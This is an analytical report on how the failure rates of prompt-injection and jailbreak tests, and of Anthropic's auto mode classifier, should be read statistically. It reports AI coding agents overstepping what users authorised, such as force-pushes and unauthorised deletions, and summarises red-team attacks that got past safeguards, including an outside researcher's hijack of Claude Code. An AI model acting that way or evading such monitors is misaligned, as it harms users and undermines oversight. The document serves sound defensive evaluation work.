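Anthropic also tested its models as computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its graphical interface. It used Shade, Gray Swan's attack tool, to make 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all.

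| Model | Reasoning | Successful tries, no extra safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful tries, probes on | Scenarios broken, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | on | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | off | 0.39% | 1 of 14 | 0.43% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | on | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | 6.21% | 9 of 14 | 3.75% | 9 of 14 |
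| Claude Mythos 5 | on | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | on | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | off | 6.04% | 7 of 14 | 3.82% | 7 of 14 |

The 0.54% in the first row comes from about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. In that scenario, 7.5% of 200 attempts succeeded, while none of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 did. If the attempts were independent, the Wilson interval would run from about 0.3% to 0.9%. That range understates the uncertainty, because a different set of 14 scenarios might have included no weak ones, or three.

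Statisticians call this clustering. Results within a cluster (here, a scenario) resemble each other more than results from different clusters do, so each extra try adds less information than a try at a new scenario would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures the resemblance. It is 0 when tries at the same scenario are no more alike than any others, and 1 when every try at a scenario has the same result. With *m* tries per scenario, clustering multiplies the squared standard error by

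1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

When ρ is 1, this factor equals *m*, and 200 attempts at a scenario give only as much information as one. Even a small ρ matters when *m* is large. In the Opus 5 example, the standard error is about four times as large when calculated from the 14 scenario rates instead of the 2,800 attempts, so the attempts carry roughly as much information as 190 independent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended that evaluators of language models report standard errors and apply this correction when test questions come in related groups. Bowyer and colleagues (2025) objected that such standard errors rest on the central limit theorem, the result that justifies the normal approximation, and make small tests look more certain than they are. Their title sets the threshold at "a few hundred" data points, far more than the fourteen scenarios here. The corrected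 standard error for Opus 5 depends entirely on one broken scenario, and the range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate again includes negative values. For a test like this, the scenario count with an exact interval is the safer figure, even though the interval is very wide, from 0.2% to 34%.

The right unit also depends on what the reader wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's publication AI 800-3 from February 2026, separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Repeating the same questions can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the tester likes, but it can't remove the uncertainty in generalized accuracy that comes from testing a limited set of questions. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark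 but not on questions of that kind in general. A company deploying an agent nearly always wants generalized accuracy, since its own tasks won't be the 14 that the developer tested.

NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which gives each question its own difficulty and estimates how much the difficulties vary. The agency tried the model on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. It often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it makes more assumptions about the data.

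### Comparing two rates

In the computer-use table, the success rate against Opus 5 with reasoning off is 0.39% without the probes and 0.43% with them. The increase is one more success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic calls "not distinguishable from noise".

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is larger, but it is also based on few scenarios. With reasoning on and no extra safeguards, Opus 4.8 broke in seven of the 14 scenarios and Opus 5 broke in one. Both models faced the same scenarios, so only those in which exactly one model broke help show which is more robust. If the models were equally robust, each would be equally likely to be the one that broke in any of those scenarios.

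Anthropic reports that seven computer-use scenarios broke Opus 4.8 and one broke Opus 5, but not whether that one was among the seven. McNemar's test compares the models using only the scenarios that broke one and not the other. If the scenario that broke Opus 5 was among the seven, there were six of these, all against Opus 4.8. A split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would have a 3% chance if the models were equally likely to break. If it was a different scenario, the split was seven to one, and the chance is 7%. Whether the result meets the conventional 5% threshold therefore depends on a detail that isn't public. The improvement is almost certainly real, since Opus 4.8 also broke in 81 of the 129 browser scenarios and Opus 5 in only 11, but the computer-use test alone would have been weak evidence for it.

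### Seven safeguards around one model

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) shows how sampling error, clustering and the judge's behaviour combine in practice. The study tested seven safeguards, one at a time, around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search looked for a jailbreak that would get past the safeguard. The researchers ran each search three times from different random starting points, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard.

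With no safeguard, 74% of attempts succeeded (Wilson interval 69% to 79%). A guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses, cut the rate to 3%. With five of the other six safeguards, the rate was between 72% and 75%, inside the interval for the unprotected model.

Those five safeguards may still have a small effect despite being inside the interval, because one that stopped two or three attacks in a hundred would probably look the same. Alotaibi and Ahmed had more direct evidence for four of them. They passed 800 attack prompts from the various searches through each safeguard, and these four blocked 0, 0, 7 and 30.

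The sixth safeguard runs several altered copies of each prompt and takes a vote among the responses. It lowered the attack's success rate to 65%, with an interval from 59% to 70%. That interval overlaps slightly with the one for the unprotected model, but intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, although people often assume otherwise. The paired comparison is more sensitive. In 43 attempts the attack succeeded only without the safeguard, and in 15 only with it. If the safeguard had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 10,000.

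The published intervals treat the 300 attempts as independent, although they cover only 100 requests. The researchers found a correlation of 0.62 between two runs against the unprotected model, meaning that the search mostly succeeded and failed on the same requests. Putting 0.62 and three runs into the clustering formula gives a factor of 2.24, so the 300 attempts carry about as much information as 134 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 67% to 81% for requests of this kind, but shrinks to roughly 71% to 77% for these exact 100 requests, because every run used all of them. In a mixed model of the sort NIST describes, covering all the safeguards, the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded.

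These intervals don't account for grading errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to grade the responses, and it refused to grade 28 of the 300 from the unprotected model, presumably because the text was harmful. The researchers sent the ungraded responses to a second model, which judged most of them to be successful attacks. A program that counts anything other than a clear "success" as safe would have recorded an attack success rate of 66% for the unprotected model, below the published interval. It would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for the unprotected model and every safeguard except the guard model, whose responses the grader never refused to judge.

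The grader and the target model both introduced randomness. In 4.7% of cases, the grader changed its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded when given the same prompt twice. The target model also responded differently to 6.3% of prompts on a rerun, even though the researchers had set it to pick the most likely word every time.

### Adding up the layers

Developers often stack safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two layers see the same input and let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, the share that passes both is

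*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is now the correlation between the two layers' failures. Multiplying the rates is correct only when ρ is zero. For layers that let through 10% and 20%, a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the combined rate from 2% to 5.6%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared predictions based on separate tests of each safeguard with the measured performance of the assembled stack. They left out the guard model because it would have hidden the effect of the other safeguards. When the remaining six were tested separately, all six failed on the same 47% of requests, so the predicted failure rate for the stack was 47%. This prediction already allows for correlated failures, but 57% of attacks on the six together succeeded. The predictions were also too low for all four pairs of safeguards that they tested. Stacking also blocked more harmless requests than predicted.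 All seven layers together refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate tests.

These were jailbreaks of small, older models, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to prompt injection or to current products, but the lesson about method does. Anthropic designed the two layers of auto mode, its probes and its classifier, to fail independently. It tested both layers together, so the result of zero in 129 doesn't depend on whether that independence holds.

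On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the full stack of seven stopped all 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that they found no successful attack within their search budget, "not as a measured zero". The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% if the attempts count as the trials, and 3% if the requests do. The stack also refused all 500 harmless requests that the researchers sent it. (The model on its own had already refused most of them.)

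### The doubt that no interval covers

A confidence interval describes what would happen if the tester drew more attacks from the same source. Real attackers choose their own attacks, and they have good reason to choose ones the tester left out.

The guard model is the clearest example. It let through 3% of attacks from the first automated search, with an interval from 1.6% to 5.6%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a language model that revises its own prompts, which got past the guard in 19% of attempts, with an interval from 15% to 24%, using about one thirtieth of the search budget. Each interval is a reasonable estimate for one attacker. A thousand more attempts with the first attacker would have narrowed its interval without showing how often the second gets through.

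The guard's advantage over no safeguard also nearly disappeared. The first attacker succeeded in 74% of attempts on the unprotected model. The second succeeded in 22%, and in 19% when the guard was in place. That small difference probably understates the guard's contribution, because the researchers gave their attackers extra search against protected systems. Even so, a buyer who had seen only the first test would have expected the guard to stop nearly everything.

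Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only if its assumptions do. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) examines several of these defences. One type makes altered copies of a prompt, classifies each, and takes a majority vote. The guarantee requires the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the majority's true share to exceed one half. If five copies all agree, the 95% interval starts at 48%, which is too low, but with six it starts at 54%. The statistics are sound, but the guarantee also requires the harmful part of the prompt to have a particular form, such as a short string at the end. If an attack lacks that form, the guarantee doesn't apply, however many copies agree.

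Pratap and colleagues also tested a filter that flags statistically unusual text. Its developers had reported that nearly 90% of the strings from one older attack were far outside the normal range. In 3,000 test records of jailbreaks written in ordinary language, the filter detected none. Those records came from a collection of 100 prompts, so the rule of three, applied to prompts rather than records, allows a true detection rate of up to 3% for prompts of that kind. That bound is quite informative about this type of attack, for which the earlier 90% figure was no guide.

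More trials reduce sampling error, but they don't settle whether the result holds for other kinds of attack. Testers can reduce that doubt only by trying attacks that differ from each other, including adaptive ones, and even then nobody can say how much it shrinks. An upper bound of 2.3% for Opus 5 in auto mode therefore needs the qualifier "against attacks like these" whenever it is quoted.

### Official guidance and published practice

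The US government's advice on reporting uncertainty is recent and mostly concerns other kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluation, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. NIST expects to write separate guidelines for other types of evaluation. Its next draft on evaluation methods, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about how much AI systems increase what people can do.

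*Best Practice* (2026) has a similar gap, as it explicitly excludes safeguard testing, red teaming and the interpretation of results. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, and it builds on the NIST draft. It advises evaluators to consider whether a test has enough items to detect the differences they care about, and to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. Both steps would also improve many tests of safety controls.

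Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 follows some of this advice. It states the number of scenarios and attempts in each adaptive prompt injection test and gives both attempt-level and scenario-level rates, so a reader can calculate most of the intervals above. The tables have no intervals, and according to their captions, the highlighting of the best scores ignores the margin of error.

Anthropic does print margins elsewhere in the same document. In a test of election-related conversations, Opus 5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, "± 4%". The test ran 12 scenarios ten times each, and the caption doesn't explain how Anthropic calculated the margin. If the 120 conversations were independent and each either passed or failed, a 95% margin would be about five points, and clustering within the 12 scenarios could make it larger. Publishing the number of successes in each scenario would let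 readers check the margin and make the paired comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

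## How can one control have published failure rates of 17%, 7% and 0%?

Two Anthropic posts, from March and August 2026, give five failure rates for auto mode, the classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions.

| Published | Dangerous items in the test | Let through | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Real actions in which the agent overstepped | 9 of 52 | 17% |
| March | Simulated data leaks | 57 of 1,000 | 5.7% |
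| August | Dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers | 116 of 1,053 | 11% |
| August | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company | not published | 7% |
| August | Prompt injections by Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |

A reader could easily take 17%, 7% and 0% for a record of steady improvement. For the most part they are results for different dangers. (Anthropic gives only percentages for the March tests, and the counts follow from them.)

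### Real mistakes and simulated leaks

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, meaning that it understands the task but goes further than the user would allow. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is private. An attacker may have hijacked it with a prompt injection. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because it had examples from its own testing.

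The 17% is the miss rate for overeager behaviour. Anthropic collected 52 real actions that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged. The set is small because Anthropic can collect an example only when the agent attempts something dangerous in a real session. The control missed nine of the 52, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%.

That interval assumes that the 52 actions are a random sample of the agent's dangerous actions, which they aren't. The set includes only actions that someone noticed, and unnoticed ones may also be harder for a classifier to spot. Anthropic also seems to have used the 52 actions while designing the classifier. It set the quick first stage to miss few of them, and it compared results on them to decide how much of the session the classifier should see. Controls usually do somewhat better on cases their designers have worked with than on new ones.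 Both problems suggest that 17% is too low, but neither shows by how much.

The quick stage alone missed only 6.6% of the real actions and 1.8% of the simulated leaks, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the slower stage cut the mistaken blocks to 0.4% and raised the two miss rates to 17% and 5.7%. Anthropic could therefore have quoted 6.6% for a stricter product, one that stopped about one harmless action in twelve. (No whole number of actions out of 52 comes to 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over several runs.)

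In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, it accepted remarks like "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a codebase. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm, and it called the 17% failure rate "the honest number".

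The simulated leaks were easier for the classifier to catch. The interval for their failure rate, 4.4% to 7.3%, lies entirely below the one for real actions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Sending passwords to an unknown server is wrong almost regardless of what the user said, so the classifier seldom has to interpret what the user consented to.

The 0.4% false positive rate comes from 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees. Agents make many calls, so mistaken blocks add up. If each harmless call has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked by mistake, a session with 26 such calls has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. In the August post, Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto saw a block in about 10% of its sessions and presents this as "evidence it's doing real work". That claim is weaker because false alarms alone could produce the same figure.

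### The classifier against human reviewers

For the August post, Anthropic compared auto mode with the people it was replacing. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

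Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and that 110 got past both. Adding an average tester after auto mode would therefore have lowered the failure rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode caught and 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed were also more likely to get past testers.

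The testers had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. A developer with a live database at stake might read more carefully. Anthropic's usage data cast some doubt on that, since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. But most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so the 97% doesn't measure how often people approve dangerous ones.

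The study is good evidence that auto mode does better than a tired reviewer who clicks through prompts, whatever the right figure for people is. It doesn't test Anthropic's March warning that users who read every request carefully may be worse off in auto mode.

The 11% also isn't evidence that the classifier improved after March. If the commands were all different, its interval is about 9% to 13%, within the range for the 17%. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used, and if a few were repeated many times, the 11% is much less certain than you would expect from the number of testers. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", while many of the 52 real actions had to be judged by exactly what the user had agreed to.

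Anthropic also studied sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

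These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. Estimating that would also require knowing how often each kind of session gets flagged. People also chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. The comparison is consistent with the controlled study but would be weak evidence on its own.

### Apollo Research's attacks

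The 7% comes from a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and threats related to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of the successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds uncommitted work.

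Apollo tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

This is better evidence of improvement than any comparison between March and August, because the old and new versions faced the same attacks. The 7% is slightly too low, though, because it includes the attacks that Anthropic had used to make its fixes. A rate for the unseen attacks alone would be fairer, but Anthropic doesn't give one. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, and the new version caught half of those but missed 2% of the ones the old version had caught, its failure rate on unseen attacks would be just under 8%, so the distortion may be small.

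Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a confidence interval for the 7% failure rate, because the company doesn't publish the number of attacks. It describes these attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic hadn't seen any of the 72 prompt injection scenarios that Trajectory Labs used. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, and none against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

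The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on each model's failure rate if the attempts are independent. If scenarios are counted instead of attempts, the bound is about 4%, so as many as one in 24 scenarios of this kind might produce a failure within ten attempts. The 4% bound is safer to use because the attempts are clustered by scenario.

Trajectory Labs also ran the models with auto mode off and every permission check skipped. On average, 0.09% of attempts succeeded. If that average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, a single model without auto mode would have about an even chance of withstanding all 720 attempts. If auto mode made no difference, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both successes fell in the runs without it.

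The models resisted almost every attack on their own, so the test could show little about what auto mode added. Anthropic's browser tests are much better evidence that auto mode works against prompt injection, because there it reduced the number of broken scenarios for Mythos 5 from 71 to none.

The attacks weren't feeble, however. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gave way to 19.03% of them with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a mode in which Codex checks actions automatically. That is 137 successes against 42, so an automatic check can make a large difference when the model behind it is easier to hijack. (OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.)

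Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't in the comparison. Anthropic points out that every model tested therefore faced attacks that were new to it. That makes the comparison between models more even, but it also makes the test easier than one in which the attacker optimises the attacks on the model being tested.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

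The highest reported rate at which auto mode misses an agent's own overreach is 81%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets, the scale of the change or the level of risk was not. They judged each of the agent's 253 actions that changed something.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, describes the test in more detail. The requests covered four kinds of task: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting files left over from software builds. Each task came in 32 versions, which varied how precisely the user worded the request, how much the action could affect and whether the setting was low-risk or high-risk. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus judged whether each action was authorised,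 and people checked its verdicts.

By this count, 142 actions went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of them (81%) through. The published interval, 73.8% to 87.4%, is about as wide as it would be if the actions were independent, but they came from at most 128 requests and only four kinds of task. The uncertainty about other kinds of work is certainly larger.

Of these 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't check. The published percentages imply that 51 of the 115 misses were among those edits. The classifier blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised actions that did reach it, so its own miss rate was 70%.

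Whether to count the 51 edits depends on what the reader wants to know. The agent's route makes no difference to a user who cares about unauthorised changes. Anthropic exempted these edits because users can review them through version control. Such edits might also be less common at a company whose tools all work. Ji and colleagues report that agents turned to editing files when the command-line tool they expected was unavailable, and the miss rate for deleting leftover build files reached 92.9%.

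The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions that reached it (32%) and 30% of the unauthorised ones, so on these requests it was no better than chance at telling the two apart. According to Machine Heart, auto mode as a whole blocked 9.2% of authorised actions in low-risk settings and 34.8% in high-risk ones. The classifier seems to have responded to how dangerous an action looked rather than whether the user had permitted it.

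This matches what Anthropic had found in its own misses. If the classifier is good at recognising danger and poor at judging consent, a test made up almost entirely of hard questions about consent ought to give a much higher miss rate than 17%. Ji and colleagues also say that the results come from different workloads and don't contradict each other. (They describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, which isn't quite right. Anthropic used ordinary traffic for the false positive rate and 52 selected actions for the miss rate.)

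The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier with Apollo's help. The added context might help with some of these requests, such as a deletion that would destroy uncommitted work, but it wouldn't help with an edit that never reaches the classifier.

### An outside attack and Anthropic's reply

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, with auto mode on, to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of runs. He tried three variants five times each, so 10 or 11 of the 15 runs must have succeeded. For 10 of 15, the exact 95% confidence interval is 38% to 88%.

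More runs would narrow that range but wouldn't make the rate comparable to Anthropic's. Rehberger measured how reliably one attack works once he had found it, while Trajectory Labs measured how often a varied set of attacks works. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) also accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The 72 scenarios tested prompt injection, so their 0% result isn't evidence about this kind of attack.

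Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature that relies on a "best-effort classifier" and offers no security guarantee.

Anthropic had sounded more confident earlier in the summer, when its employee Cat Wu told a conference that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" and promised to publish evaluations. When the August figures came out, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Rehberger's attack appeared less than three weeks later.

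Anthropic's documentation has been similarly uneven. A September version of *Choose a permission mode* listed the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None", though it noted that a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, adds further protection. Rehberger and Willison both recommend a sandbox for agents that run unattended. In its October configuration guide, Anthropic calls the classifier a "second gate" behind the ordinary permission rules. It advises administrators to use a fixed rule for any action that must never run, because such a rule blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

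More people now depend on the classifier. According to Anthropic, auto mode became the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor with version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, having previously been the default only on certain plans.

### Which figures conflict

Two failure rates conflict only if they describe the same version of a control, facing the same danger and counted in the same way, and chance can't explain the difference. No two of the rates for auto mode meet these conditions. The 17%, 11%, 7% and 5.7% are miss rates for four different collections of dangerous actions. The 0% is the attack success rate for a whole system, in which the model resisted nearly every attack before auto mode was needed.

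Anthropic's 17% and the 70% from Ji and colleagues come closest to conflicting. Both measure how often the classifier alone misses an agent exceeding its permission. The choice of cases probably explains the gap, which is too large to be sampling error. A company whose staff give precise instructions has some reason to expect a rate nearer 17%. If staff type vague instructions such as "clean up the old jobs" on shared systems, the company should take the 70% seriously.

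The zero and Rehberger's 60% to 80% are compatible too. Both involve Opus 5 in auto mode, but the attacks were of different kinds.

The real disagreement is between Anthropic's two descriptions of auto mode: a classifier that had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and a best-effort convenience feature. Only the first would be a reasonable substitute for a sandbox. The published rates fit the second description much better, including Anthropic's own finding that auto mode let through about one clearly dangerous command in nine.

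## How do AI developers present their failure rates?

The industry has no standard for measuring or reporting prompt injection, so each developer chooses its own test, unit and level of detail. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared four developers' disclosures and found that no two matched.

| Developer and model | Surfaces tested | What it published | Residual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Attack success rates with and without safeguards | In the browser, 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them |
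| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors, which link the model to outside services | A robustness score of 0.963 | 3.7% |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None | A statement that resistance had increased | Not published |
| Meta, Llama models | Agent tasks from a public benchmark | Attack success rates with and without its guardrail software | 1.75% with the guardrails |

Anthropic's 31.5% is by far the highest figure here, but VentureBeat considers it the most solid of the four disclosures because Anthropic names the surface, the number of tries and the kind of attacker. That is a fair point about openness, but the figure doesn't show whether Claude is easier to hijack than its rivals, since Anthropic's published results for that browser test cover only Claude models. Developers also have an incentive to test gently or publish nothing, because a developer that tests with strong attackers and publishes the results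 will look worse than one that doesn't.

VentureBeat's figures for Claude without safeguards are accurate. Anthropic repeats them in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, with 7.03% for Opus 4.8 in the coding test and 31.5% in the browser. VentureBeat's rows for OpenAI and Google need more explanation because OpenAI has published much more since June, and Google had already tested Gemini against prompt injection but reported the work outside its model card.

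### Scores that count successes

OpenAI usually reports robustness scores. On the connectors test GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, and its predecessor GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 0.998. The score fell by about 3.5%, which sounds minor. The failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, more than eighteenfold. Out of 1,000 such attacks, the older model would let through two and the newer one 37. (OpenAI rounds the scores to three decimals, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 15 to 25.)

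VentureBeat points out that OpenAI did not describe this as a regression. Anthropic said plainly that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in the coding test.

The next table converts OpenAI's main results since April 2026. GPT-Red is OpenAI's automated attacker.

| Test | Model | Published as | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors, known attacks | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| Connectors, known attacks | GPT-5.5 | 0.963 | 3.7% |
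| GPT-Red, indirect injection | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.23% | 3.77% |
| GPT-Red, indirect injection | GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 0.21% |
| GPT-Red, direct injection | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% failures | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red, direct injection | GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 0.01% |

OpenAI made the two results for GPT-5.6 Sol public on 3 August 2026, when it added them to the model's system card, TechRepublic reported. The Astra scores come from OpenAI's September 2026 card, which also gives Sol's 96.23%.

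GPT-5.5's 0.963 and Sol's 96.23% come from different tests, and their closeness is a coincidence. The first score is for a fixed set of known attacks on connectors, and the second is for attacks by GPT-Red. A reader could easily mistake them for one series, in which the models made no progress for a generation and then improved with Astra. In the Astra card, OpenAI dropped the connectors test because recent models scored too close to the maximum, the same reason that Anthropic gave for retiring an older benchmark. The reason is good, but someone who saw the failure rate jump with GPT-5.5 can't learn from the Astra card how Astra does on those attacks.

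Direct and indirect injection also look closer as scores than as failure rates. Astra scores 99.99% against direct injection and 99.79% against indirect injection, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points, yet indirect attacks succeed about 20 times as often. The indirect figure is the relevant one for a company whose agent reads outside email. Anthropic dropped the direct injection rate from its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, arguing that indirect injection is the bigger threat to businesses. VentureBeat called the reasoning sound but noted that the change makes it harder to compare results between years.

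### Relative improvements

Meta's LlamaFirewall is guardrail software that developers can put around a model. It combines PromptGuard 2, a classifier that looks for injected instructions, with AlignmentCheck, which audits the agent's behaviour. According to VentureBeat, Meta found that the two together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks.

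Meta could truthfully describe this result as a 90% reduction, a fall of almost 16 percentage points, or one attack in 57 still succeeding. The 90% figure is the most impressive but gives a buyer the least information about the remaining risk, because a control that lowers a failure rate from 50% to 5% also achieves a 90% reduction.

A relative reduction can help estimate how well the same guardrails would protect another model. If a model fails 31.5% of the time on its own, a 90% reduction would leave about 3%. That holds only if the guardrails catch the same share of the attacks that fool this model as they caught on AgentDojo, and attacks that fool a strong model may well be harder to detect. VentureBeat objects that Meta graded its guardrails on a public benchmark instead of grading a model on a surface that a security team would recognise. The 1.75% figure is therefore a poor forecast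 for any particular product, but it is decent evidence that the guardrails have some effect.

VentureBeat reported that Google's model card for Gemini 3 described safety improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute attack success rates by surface. Readers can't work out the rate from a relative improvement alone. Halving it could mean going from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%, and a company might accept an agent in the second case but refuse it in the first. Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier reported that training Gemini on prompt injections from an automated attacker lowered the attack success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks.

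The size of a relative improvement also depends on the test. In OpenAI's own test with GPT-Red, the failure rate fell about 18-fold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The Astra card also reports an outside test by Gray Swan, with 1,810 attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. In that test, the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about threefold.

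The number of tries explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. On a smaller version of the same benchmark, going from one try to 15 shrank the ratio between Sol's rate and Claude Opus 5's by only about a third. The rest may come from training, since OpenAI trained both Sol and Astra against GPT-Red's attacks. The threefold figure is therefore better evidence about attackers from outside OpenAI.

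### Claude in the browser, from preview to zero

Anthropic has several times published failure rates for its browser agent, which began as a preview of a Chrome extension in August 2025. They show how much a figure depends on whether it describes the model alone or the product around it. All the rates below are shares of attempts, and the 2026 results are for models that reasoned before acting.

| Published | Model | Safeguards | Model alone | With safeguards |
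|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Those of the original preview | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Improved version | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Those in the Chrome and Cowork products | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Auto mode | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Auto mode | 3.70% | 0% |

The original safeguards stopped less than a quarter of the attacks that would have worked against Sonnet 4, and only about one in twenty of those that would have worked against Opus 4.5.

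In November 2025 Anthropic announced the improved safeguards together with Opus 4.5, which it said set "a new standard" in resisting injections. Its chart shows the effect of each change separately. With the old safeguards, switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 lowers the failure rate from 10.7% to 7.6%, while updating only the safeguards on Sonnet 4 lowers it to 2.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the safeguards, and customers who stayed on Sonnet 4 would have received most of it.

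The chart shows 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards, while the text beneath it gives "a 1% attack success rate". The trade publication PYMNTS repeated the 1% in *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Rounding to a whole number is normal, but at a rate this low it leaves out more than a quarter of the failures. It also exaggerates the lead over Sonnet 4.5, whose 1.9% rounds up to 2%, so that a rate about a quarter lower appears to be half as high.

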